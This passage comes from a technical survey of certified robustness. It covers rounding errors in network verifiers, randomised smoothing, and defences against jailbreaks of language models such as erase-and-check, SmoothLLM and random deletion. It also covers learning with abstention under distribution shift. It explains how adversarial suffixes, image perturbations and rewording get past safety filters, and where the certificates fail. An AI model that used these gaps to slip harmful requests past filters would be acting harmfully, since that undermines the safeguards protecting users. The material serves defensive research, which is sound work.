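where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the exact network's margin and *E* limits the effect of rounding anywhere within ε of the input. It rejected every false certificate from these experiments. The price is small for MNIST, where certified accuracy falls from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment brings it back up to 27.52%. An older verifier that accounts for rounding, ERAN, did worse on the same CIFAR10 network. Its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison counted only part of the rounding error.

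Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid rounding entirely. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. So if a unit's inputs and weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in its sum total at most 2^24, no intermediate result needs rounding, whatever the order of addition. The same holds for multiples of a fixed binary fraction, such as 1/8. Large numbers that cancel each other, as in Szász and colleagues' trick, break this condition. Most trained networks break it too, because their weights have long binary fractions. The guarantee also fails if the hardware silently switches to a 16-bit format to save time.

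In its slides, Continental announces two verifiers that account for every possible order of addition, and reports that they can bound the networks that misled the other verifiers. Another approach is to verify the network's program code instead of a mathematical description of the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested general software verifiers on such code. One of their examples is the function *z*/(1 + |*z*|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in the 32-bit format. Murray notes that the networks in their benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solved few of the tasks.

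Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic. VNN-COMP's stricter rules for 2026 don't change this, since they test whether counterexamples, but not proofs, hold on a real machine. A bug in the verifier's code can also make a claimed proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check.

Such a proof can be much simpler than the search that found it. For the network that needed a split at *z* = 0, the proof would consist of the two cases and the inequalities to add up in each, and a checker would only confirm the arithmetic. For a large network the list of cases may be very long, but the checker can still be a short program that people can inspect or verify.

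*TorchLean* (2026) applies this idea in Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. An outside verifier may propose bounds for every step of a network's calculation, and a checker confirms that each bound follows from the previous ones and that together they imply the property. The theorem holds for a precisely defined version of the network's arithmetic. *TorchLean* explicitly assumes that a graphics processor follows that definition, and engineers have to test or justify this assumption separately.

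## Can random changes to the input certify large networks?

Deterministic verification gets harder as networks grow, because a verifier has to reason about what the units inside can do. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this by running the network instead of analysing it. A program adds random noise to an input thousands of times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change how often each answer comes up by much, whatever the network does with any single copy.

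Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the largest radius provable for Gaussian noise without knowing more about the network.

### From a vote to a radius

To certify an image *x*, one chooses a noise level σ and proceeds in four steps:

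1. Make 100 copies of *x*, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number, and note the network's most common answer, A.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network labels A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that the network answers A on a noisy copy. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a bound that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
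4. If *p* is above one half, certify that the vote stays A for every change of Euclidean length less than R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies for the same reason that a team needs new prompts to test a filter it chose using a test set.

The formula comes from working out the most damage an attacker could do. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on *x*, and changing *x* by δ moves the cloud by δ without changing its shape. The region of inputs that the network labels A contains at least a share *p* of the original cloud. The attack succeeds only if that region contains at most half of the moved cloud.

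Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about the region's shape, so they look for the worst possible shape. Moving the cloud by δ makes points far in that direction more probable and points on the opposite side less probable. The region therefore loses the most probability if it consists of everything on the opposite side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this argument exact.

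For the region to contain a share *p* of the original cloud, the flat boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*. After the move, the region contains a share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is more than one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Any other shape keeps at least as much of the cloud, so the result holds for any network. The radius can't be improved without more information, because a network with a flat boundary would have exactly this one. Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance to the nearest error, but for them the flat boundary was an approximation, whereas here it is the worst case.

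Suppose σ is 0.5, half the range from black to white. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, *p* is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 3.81 and the radius is about 1.9. If 99% of the copies agree, *p* is 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15. A change of length 1 would then leave A with at least 61% of the vote.

The certified radius grows only slowly with the number of copies. Even if the network gave the same answer everywhere, so that the true radius was infinite, a million copies would raise the certified radius only from 1.9 to about 2.2.

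The 0.1% limit on the chance of error holds for each input separately, whatever the input distribution, because the defender draws the noise after the input arrives. This includes inputs designed by an attacker, though an attacker who can submit thousands of inputs may still benefit from an unlucky draw. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as ever when it classifies a single image without noise.

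### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise of the same strength as they used for certification. They then certified 500 ImageNet test images. The table gives the best noise level they found for each radius. The last column shows how far each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image can move if a change as long as the radius is spread evenly across them.

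| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Even change per number, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.31 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 1.97 |

At the time, no other method could certify anything on full-size ImageNet images. The third column shows the drawback of stronger noise, which permits larger certified radii but also hides the details that distinguish one class from another.

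Certifying one image took 110 seconds, so the 500 images took about 15 hours. Getting an answer without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain by changing an image until the vote is nearly tied, even where the winning answer can't change.

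These figures date from 2019. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71%. They used a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images from noise, to clean up every noisy copy before passing it to a standard classifier. The same proof still applies because the cleaning step becomes part of the network being certified.

### Why the guarantee is thin for large images

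A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, moves each colour value by only a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Attacks usually spread their changes over the whole image.

The σ needed to certify the same change per number grows with image size. When all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is 3.81σ. The usual CIFAR10 limit is eight steps per number. In a 32-by-32 image, a change of that size in every number has a length of 1.74, so σ has to be at least 0.46. In a 224-by-224 image, the length is 12.2, so σ has to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white.

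Other kinds of noise don't solve this. In 2020, Blum and colleagues proved that if noise protects every possible network against a change of ε to each of an input's *d* numbers, its typical size on nearly all of those numbers must grow in proportion to ε√*d*. If the noise stays the same size, the certified change per number shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*.

Cohen and colleagues reply that classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger images. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 turns each original pixel into a block of 16. Averaging a block cuts its noise to a quarter, so a classifier can tolerate a σ four times as large, which makes the radius four times as large too. The certified change per number then stays the same instead of shrinking. This works to the extent that neighbouring pixels repeat each other. The stronger noise destroys fine detail that the classifier needs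 if the extra pixels carry it.

### Images shown to language models

Some language models accept images along with text, and an attacker can alter an image until the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the request fixed, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and had a second language model judge each answer harmful or harmless. These judgments turn the free-text answers into a vote between two classes, so the same formula gives a radius around the image.

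They also measured how using fewer copies in the vote affects running time and the certified radius. On four graphics processors, the vote took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. The radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. This is close to what the formula implies, since a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.6 with 10,000.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that the judge mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones as often as the reverse. A judge that is too lenient can produce false certificates at an error rate well below one half. Suppose the model's answers are harmless on only 45% of the noisy copies, and the judge passes all of these and a fifth of the harmful ones. It then labels 56% of the answers harmless,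 and with enough copies the procedure would certify "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful.

The certificate covers changes to the image but not an attacker's rewording of the request. Seferis and colleagues call the search for a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" an open problem.

### Erase-and-check

Text allows a simpler kind of certificate for one common attack, in which someone appends a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure called *erase-and-check*. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, up to *d* tokens, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt.

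Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let α be any suffix of at most *d* tokens. The proof takes two lines:

1. Erasing the last |α| tokens of P + α leaves P, so P is one of the versions that the filter checks.
2. The filter flags P, so the procedure blocks P + α.

The argument works for any filter and any suffix, including suffixes from attacks that nobody has invented yet. One flagged version is enough, so the argument doesn't require noise or a majority. A harmful prompt has a certificate whenever the filter flags the original, which makes certified accuracy easy to measure. On a standard set of harmful prompts, certified accuracy was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. These percentages don't fall as *d* grows.

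Each additional check is another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. With *d* = 20 there are 21 checks. If each erred independently on 1% of harmless prompts, the procedure would block 1 − 0.99²¹ = 19% of them. In the experiments, it passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. If errors were independent, a 97% pass rate would require each check to err on only about 0.15% of harmless prompts. But versions of the same prompt are very similar, so a filter tends to be right or wrong about many of them together. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened harmless prompts as harmless.

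Some false alarms are unavoidable, however good the filter is. Erasing the end of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb", and if the filter flags that shorter text, the procedure blocks the whole question. The certificate requires this because it must cover any words added after a harmful opening, including words that change the meaning.

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens added elsewhere, but the number of checks grows quickly.

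- For one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere, the filter has to check nearly 2,000 versions.
- For three tokens scattered anywhere, it has to check about 167,000.
- For 20 scattered tokens, it has to check about 7 × 10²⁰.

Checking a random selection is faster but loses the guarantee. If a program checks 30% of the shortened versions, it has a 30% chance of including the one that matches the original prompt. The program may still catch the attack without that version, because the filter often flags others too. A randomized form of erase-and-check caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in one experiment, but a new attack could evade it more often.

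The certificate covers only added tokens. It does not cover replacing a word, correcting a misspelling or translating the prompt, because erasing tokens cannot then recover the original. It also does not cover a role-play story wrapped around a request if the story exceeds *d* tokens.

### Smoothing by random deletion

To cover replacements as well, one can delete words at random and take a vote among the classifier's predictions on the shortened texts. The certificate uses *edit distance*, the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

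Suppose a program deletes each word with probability *q*, and a share μ of the shortened copies gets the answer A. An attacker then replaces *r* words. With probability *q*^*r*, all *r* of them disappear, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, every copy that contains a replaced word gets the other answer. The share that still gets A is therefore at least

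μ − (1 − *q*^*r*).

The vote is safe if this exceeds one half. Even if every copy originally got the answer A, *q*^*r* must exceed one half, which limits the number of replacements.

| Share of words deleted | Average number of words left out of 200 | Most replacements a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 3 |
| 90% | 20 | 6 |
| 95% | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | 2 | 68 |

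To certify against many word replacements, a filter must recognise a harmful prompt from very few of its words. Removing each word with 90% probability leaves an average of two words from a 20-word prompt.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that about the same number of words remains. To keep 20 words, the rate is 90% for a text of 200 words and 97.5% for one of 800. The longer text can then have up to 27 certified replacements, instead of six at a 90% rate, but that is still only about 3% of its words. In general, a vote based on *k* remaining words can certify replacements of at most about 0.69/*k* of the text, so certifying replacements of a tenth of the words requires classifying the text from about seven remaining words.

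The proof is harder when the deletion rate depends on the length of the text. Inserting words then changes the rate, so the shortened copies of the original and edited texts no longer follow matching distributions. Huang and colleagues bound the difference for each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, and certify the largest number of edits for which no combination changes the answer.

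They tested the method on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, with average lengths between 134 and 270 words. Compared with existing methods, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more replaced words, because each additional replacement allowed multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million.

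The certificate is larger for deletions than for insertions or replacements. If the deletion rate is 90% and 99% of copies agree, the formula certifies the vote against six insertions or six replacements, but against up to 37 deletions. A filter can use the deletion certificate to defend against appended text. If 99% of a prompt's copies are classified as harmless, the vote would still be harmless after removing any 37 of the prompt's words. An attacker who starts with a prompt voted harmful therefore can't reach 99% by adding 37 or fewer words. The attacker might still get a narrow majority, so the system would have to treat close votes as undecided.

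### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects a language model rather than a separate filter. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and passes the copies to the model. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. The method relies on the observation that attack suffixes found by automatic search tend to stop working when a few of their characters change.

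The original certificate turned that observation into the assumption that changing *k* or more characters of the suffix always defeats the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For one attack on Llama 2, the curve they fitted to the success rate fell to 4.4% after six changed characters but levelled off at 1.3%, so on that curve no value of *k* makes the assumption true.

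Their replacement assumes that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* characters of its suffix have changed. If a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix and 10% of the prompt's characters are changed, ten of the changes fall in the suffix on average, and at least eight do about 86% of the time. With *k* = 8 and ε = 5%, each changed copy of the prompt defeats the attack with probability at least 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.82. A vote among ten copies then defeats it more than 99% of the time.

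The last step treats every suffix as equally fragile, but the measured success rates are averages over many prompts. If one suffix in twenty survives nearly any change and the rest survive almost none, the average is also about 5%. The defence would then fail on about 5% of prompts, no matter how many copies it uses in the vote.

The certificate also depends on the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated ε from two known attack methods and assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for wording that still works with typing errors, as most plain-language persuasion does. Unlike erase-and-check, the certificate doesn't guarantee the answer for any set of changed prompts. It is closer to a distributional guarantee for attacks like those already tested.

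### Proposals from 2026

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety classifier against an attacker who changes an image and its text together. Separate certificates for the image and the text aren't enough, because an attack can stay within both limits and still change the classifier's answer. The paper therefore computes a single worst case for Gaussian noise on the image combined with random replacement of text tokens.

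They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a classifier for text and images, using memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. On average, the joint method could certify against about three tokens appended to the text, but only 0.33 tokens when the attacker could change any token, so for most examples it could not certify against even one change. These averages come from 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods could certify something. Certification took about 500 seconds per example on a fast graphics processor.

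These radii depend on a very cautious voting rule, which flags an input if the probability of an "unsafe" vote exceeds 0.0046%, instead of requiring a majority. For image noise with σ = 1, an input then has a radius of 3.9 if half of its noisy copies get "unsafe" votes, while a majority rule would give it none. But a harmless input passes only if fewer than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies triggers a false alarm. The certificates also guarantee only that an unsafe input stays flagged, not that a safe one stays unflagged.

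*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger radii for a method that hides a random selection of tokens from the model. With 70% of the tokens visible, it reports a median certificate of eight replaced tokens, but its proof doesn't support this. Let ρ be the probability that all the replaced tokens are hidden. The attacker can move up to 1 − ρ of the vote from the winning answer to the other, so the winner's lead must exceed 2 − 2ρ. The theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, and the certification program uses that condition.

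Suppose a model always refuses a request unless it sees one trigger token. If 70% of tokens are visible in each copy, replacing a single token with the trigger makes the trigger visible in 70% of copies, which changes a unanimous refusal into a majority for compliance. Under the correct condition, certifying even one replacement requires hiding more than half of the tokens. Hiding 90% certifies at most six replacements, while the reported median is 28. The reported radii are therefore not guarantees, although the measured drop in successful attacks may still be real.

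*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also certifies against word replacements, but it first has a language model cut the prompt down to its most important words. The certified number of edits applies only to this shortened prompt. An attacker edits the full prompt the user typed, and one edit there could change which words the language model keeps.

### Rewording and translation

Rewording a prompt usually takes it outside all these certificates, and larger radii would not solve the problem. For example, someone could reword the six-word prompt "How do I build a bomb?" using six entirely different words, which is a distance of six replacements. A certificate for six replacements would cover that version, but it would also cover "What is the capital of France?" and every other six-word question, so the filter would have to give them all the same answer. Translation causes the same problem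 because it replaces nearly every word.

Edit distance counts changed words and ignores their meaning, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Some earlier certificates instead cover any replacement from a fixed list of synonyms. This includes many harmless-looking substitutions, but not synonyms missing from the list or changes to the sentence's structure.

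Another option is to convert words into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and add Gaussian noise to them. The radius is then a distance between embeddings. Huang and colleagues note that such certificates typically fail to cover even a single inserted, deleted or replaced word. A paraphrase may also lie far from the original, because the embedding is learned and isn't guaranteed to place sentences with the same meaning close together.

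## What can be guaranteed when the source of inputs changes?

Proofs about single inputs can be combined with sampling to give a guarantee for fresh inputs, as long as these come from the same distribution as the test inputs. One CIFAR10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images, meaning that it provably classifies that share correctly under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Each random image either gets a certificate or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 95% confidence, the network will correctly classify at least 64.8% of fresh images, even if someone alters them within that limit.

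The bound doesn't help when an attacker chooses both the image and the alteration, because about a third of the test images have no certificate. An attacker can submit one of these repeatedly and reduce the share of incoming images with a certificate to zero. A new camera or a new group of users can also lower this share without any attack.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

One response is to check every input on arrival and to abstain if it has no local guarantee. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built this check into the network as an extra output that means "refuse". Let *j* be the class with the highest score *y*ⱼ, and let *K*ᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score of class *i*. The score for refusing is

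*y*_refuse = max over *i* ≠ *j* of [ *y*ᵢ + (*K*ᵢ + *K*ⱼ)ε ].

A change of length ε can lower the leading score by at most *K*ⱼε and raise a rival's by at most *K*ᵢε. If the leading score exceeds *y*_refuse, the score for refusing, no rival can overtake it within ε. Suppose an image filter scores an image 3.0 for "harmless" and 1.2 for "harmful", and both constants are 2. With ε = 0.3, the score for refusing is 1.2 + (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 2.4, so the filter labels the image "harmless". With ε = 0.5, it is 3.2, so the filter refuses.

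Every answer the system gives has a local guarantee of radius ε. Any two inputs within 2ε of each other therefore get the same answer, unless the system refuses one of them, because the point halfway between them lies within ε of both. This holds whatever the source of the inputs, so it is a regional guarantee over the whole input space. If the filter blocks refused inputs and answers "harmful" for a picture, no change of length up to 2ε will get that picture through.

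As with any local guarantee, the answers can still be wrong. The filter can score a new kind of harmful picture as clearly harmless and let it through with a valid certificate. Leino and colleagues achieved 63% certified accuracy on MNIST with a Euclidean ε of 1.58. As with randomised smoothing, an attacker can force the system to abstain, and many such inputs could overload the people who review refusals.

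The check takes almost no computation at run time because a developer can compute the constants *K* in advance, but they must be true upper bounds. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier implementations were unsound in some circumstances and that an attacker could exploit this. Many relied on power iteration, which approaches the right value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs.

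### Answering only where the data settle the label

Reliable learning guarantees correct answers if the true rule belongs to a known class and the training labels contain no mistakes. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, wanted a learner that never gives a wrong answer (reliable) and seldom abstains (useful). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, found that the best strategy is to answer only where all the rules that fit the training data agree.

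Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1 and is harmful if it is at or above an unknown threshold. A learner is given 999 labelled examples drawn uniformly at random. Every threshold between the highest harmless example and the lowest harmful one fits the data, so the learner abstains in that gap and answers everywhere else. The gap's expected length is about 0.002, with about 0.001 on each side of the true threshold, unless that threshold is very close to 0 or 1. The learner never errs outside the gap, because every threshold that fits the data gives the same labels there, and the true threshold is one of them.

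This argument doesn't depend on where new inputs come from. An attacker who knows where the gap is can make the learner abstain every time, but can't make it answer wrongly. The input distribution affects only how often the learner abstains. No other error-free strategy can answer more often, because any answer inside the gap would be wrong for some threshold that fits the data.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, add protection against perturbations. Their learner gives each answer a *reliability radius* η. The answer is the original input's true label as long as the true rule is in the class and the input has been moved by less than η. If the gap runs from 0.499 to 0.501, an input at 0.3 has a radius of 0.199, the distance to the nearest point where the label is in doubt. Unlike an ordinary local guarantee, this one covers correctness.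 They prove that no learner can guarantee a larger radius. They also bound how much of a new distribution falls where the rules agree, for example for linear classifiers when the inputs shift between certain bell-shaped distributions.

### How abstention grows

The gap is small because a threshold is about the simplest rule there is. For a finite class of *N* rules and *m* examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with 95% confidence the learner abstains on at most a share

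(0.69*N* + 3) / *m*

of inputs from the training distribution. With 1,000 rules and 100,000 examples, that is 0.7%. The finite-class bound on risk grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, but this one grows with the number itself, so a class of 2^1000 filters is hopeless. Some classes really are this bad. Suppose each rule marks exactly one of *N* inputs as harmful. A harmless example then rules out only one rule, and until the harmful input turns up, the learner has to abstain on nearly every input it hasn't seen.

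Infinite classes can be even worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other. A learner of linear classifiers abstains on every new input from this distribution, however many examples it has. A straight line can always separate a new point from its neighbours on the arc, so the examples don't determine the point's label.

In high dimensions this happens with ordinary data. Suppose an input consists of 100 standard Gaussian numbers, the true rule is linear, and harmful inputs are so rare that a million training examples are all harmless. A new input lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. Along the line from the centre to that input, the training examples' positions are also standard Gaussian, and the largest of the million is only about 5. A linear rule that labels everything beyond 7 on this line harmful therefore fits all the training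 data and labels the new input harmful. A rule that labels it harmless also fits, so the learner must abstain. The same is true of almost every new input. It would take about 10²³ examples before one was likely to lie farther along this line than the new input.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan confirm in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) that, for general linear classifiers and Gaussian inputs, methods based on this region of disagreement need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The problem becomes manageable if the boundary must pass through the centre of the Gaussian, because the examples then fall on both sides of the boundary.

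### Arbitrary test inputs

If a learner may make a few errors, it can abstain much less. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantees for every class of finite VC dimension with no restriction on the test inputs. Their learner gets *n* labelled training examples and a batch of *n* test inputs without labels. The true rule must belong to the class and stay the same. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

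1. Train a classifier *h* that fits every training label.
2. Search the class for another classifier *c* that also fits every training label but disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the batch, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. Reject every input on which *h* and *c* disagree, and go back to step 2. Stop when there is no such *c*.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, *h* is wrong on at most a share ε of the batch without rejecting the input. Otherwise the true rule itself would have qualified as *c*. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, and a generalisation argument extends this to fresh inputs from the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are at most

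ε = √( 2*d* log₂(2*n*) / *n* ) + log₂(1/δ) / *n*,

where *d* is the VC dimension. For *d* = 10 and a million examples, that is about 2%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, *h* and the algorithm before choosing the batch.

The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because an attacker can find a single error and repeat it. Suppose the harmful inputs form one short interval on a line and none of them appeared in training. The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, but the learner can't tell which one from the training data. Abstaining in every gap would reject almost everything, while answering "harmless" everywhere would let through a million copies of one harmful input. A learner given the whole test batch can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, 100 test inputs, and answer "harmless" everywhere else. It then makes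 at most 100 errors, and it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs because so many of them seldom fall in one gap.

For a safety filter, though, a 2% error rate on a batch of a million means up to 20,000 misses, and an attacker may need only one. The rejection bound covers only ordinary inputs, so if the whole batch comes from a different source, the algorithm may reject all of it. The algorithm also needs the whole batch before it can classify any of it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform that must classify images immediately could still run the algorithm daily and send the rejected images for inspection.

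They prove that an error of order √(*d*/*n*) is unavoidable in this setting, compared with roughly *d*/*n* when the source stays the same. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recover the better rate by charging a fixed cost α for each abstention instead of limiting rejections separately. Their method chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst total cost over all rules that fit the training data. The expected cost per test input is at most

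α · (distance between the two distributions) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*,

where the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those that don't overlap. If abstaining costs a tenth as much as an error, the distance is 0.1, *d* is 10 and *n* is a million, the bound is 0.0104. Nearly all of that is the price of abstaining on the unfamiliar tenth.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

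Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier for any labelled data, which is NP-hard even for simple classes. *Testable learning with distribution shift*, which Klivans and colleagues introduced, aims for guarantees that a computer can deliver in reasonable time. The learner either rejects the whole batch or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

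- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Nothing is assumed about the test distribution, but the training distribution has to be a convenient one, such as a Gaussian. The main method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input's numbers, such as *x*₁*x*₂ or *x*₁²*x*₃. If the test batch's moments differ from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. This works if the true rule always lies between two polynomials that are close together on average over the training distribution. When the moments match, these two polynomials are also close together on average over the test inputs, and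 the true rule still lies between them.

The number of moments limits the method. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, so there are 3.7 trillion moments with up to four factors. For linear classifiers in general position, Klivans and colleagues need moments whose degree grows as ε shrinks. For convex regions, they prove that any such learner takes time exponential in the dimension *d*, compared with roughly √*d* for ordinary learning.

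The guarantee also weakens if no single rule in the class fits both the training and the test labels. Let λ be the smallest sum of training and test error that one rule can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of order λ is unavoidable. If what people consider harmful changes after training, λ may be large. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that one can't in general estimate λ without test labels.

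Early methods could also reject a batch over a tiny difference. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient methods that tolerate a shift proportional to ε. They repeatedly find and remove regions where almost all the test inputs are outliers. The same technique yielded the first efficient algorithms that abstain on single inputs, again for training distributions such as the Gaussian. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made this much faster for several classes by using the trained classifier's answers to help find outliers.

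Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting a whole batch is as hard as picking out the unfamiliar inputs in it, up to a reasonable factor in running time. Suppose a learner accepts a batch of *m* training inputs but rejects a batch of *m* test inputs. Swapping one input at a time turns the first batch into the second, so at least one swap must change the probability of rejection by at least about 1/*m*. That makes the learner a weak detector of individual test inputs, and many weak detectors can be combined into a strong one.

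*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that abstaining on single inputs is hard even for rules like "A and B and C", because an efficient method would also learn rules like "(A and B) or (C and D)" from examples, a problem that has been open for decades. By the equivalence, such hardness results also apply to batch rejection, including for linear classifiers. The 2026 paper gets around them for linear classifiers by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test batch.

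### Why none of this runs on large networks

Some guarantees exist for small networks. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first efficient testable learners for networks that predict a number. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs. For more general networks, it includes a factor of 2 raised to the power *k*^1.5 · 2^(*t*−1)/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, where *k* is the number of units in the first layer and *t* is the number of layers. With 100 first-layer units, three layers and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 40,000.

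The main obstacle is that large networks can fit any labels, and faster computers would not remove it. A two-layer network with 103,074 parameters can fit all of CIFAR10's training images and give one new image any label, so a reliable learner for this class of networks would abstain on every new image. With 203,072 parameters, such a network can fit the 50,000 training images and disagree with *h* on all 50,000 images in a new batch, so Rejectron could reject the whole batch in its first round.

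A smaller class would avoid this, but then nobody knows whether it contains the true rule. The lowest of Dziugaite and Roy's upper estimates of the VC dimension for their MNIST networks is 26 million. Even with that estimate, Rejectron's formula requires about 200 billion labelled examples to bring ε down to 10%. The moment-based methods have a different problem, because images and prompts are far from Gaussian. Kalai and Kanade suggest running the same algorithms with ordinary network training in place of the exact search, but the proofs no longer apply.

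### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many systems use a simpler safeguard called *out-of-distribution detection*, which flags inputs unlike the training data. It can work well in practice, but a useful detector has to accept most ordinary inputs, and a new source may produce only inputs that it accepts. Each input would look normal on its own, even if a thousand near-identical ones would look suspicious together.

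Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a learner can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from ordinary data alone. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. Some of the assumptions behind these theorems may fail in practice. Fang and Li also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in certain practical settings.

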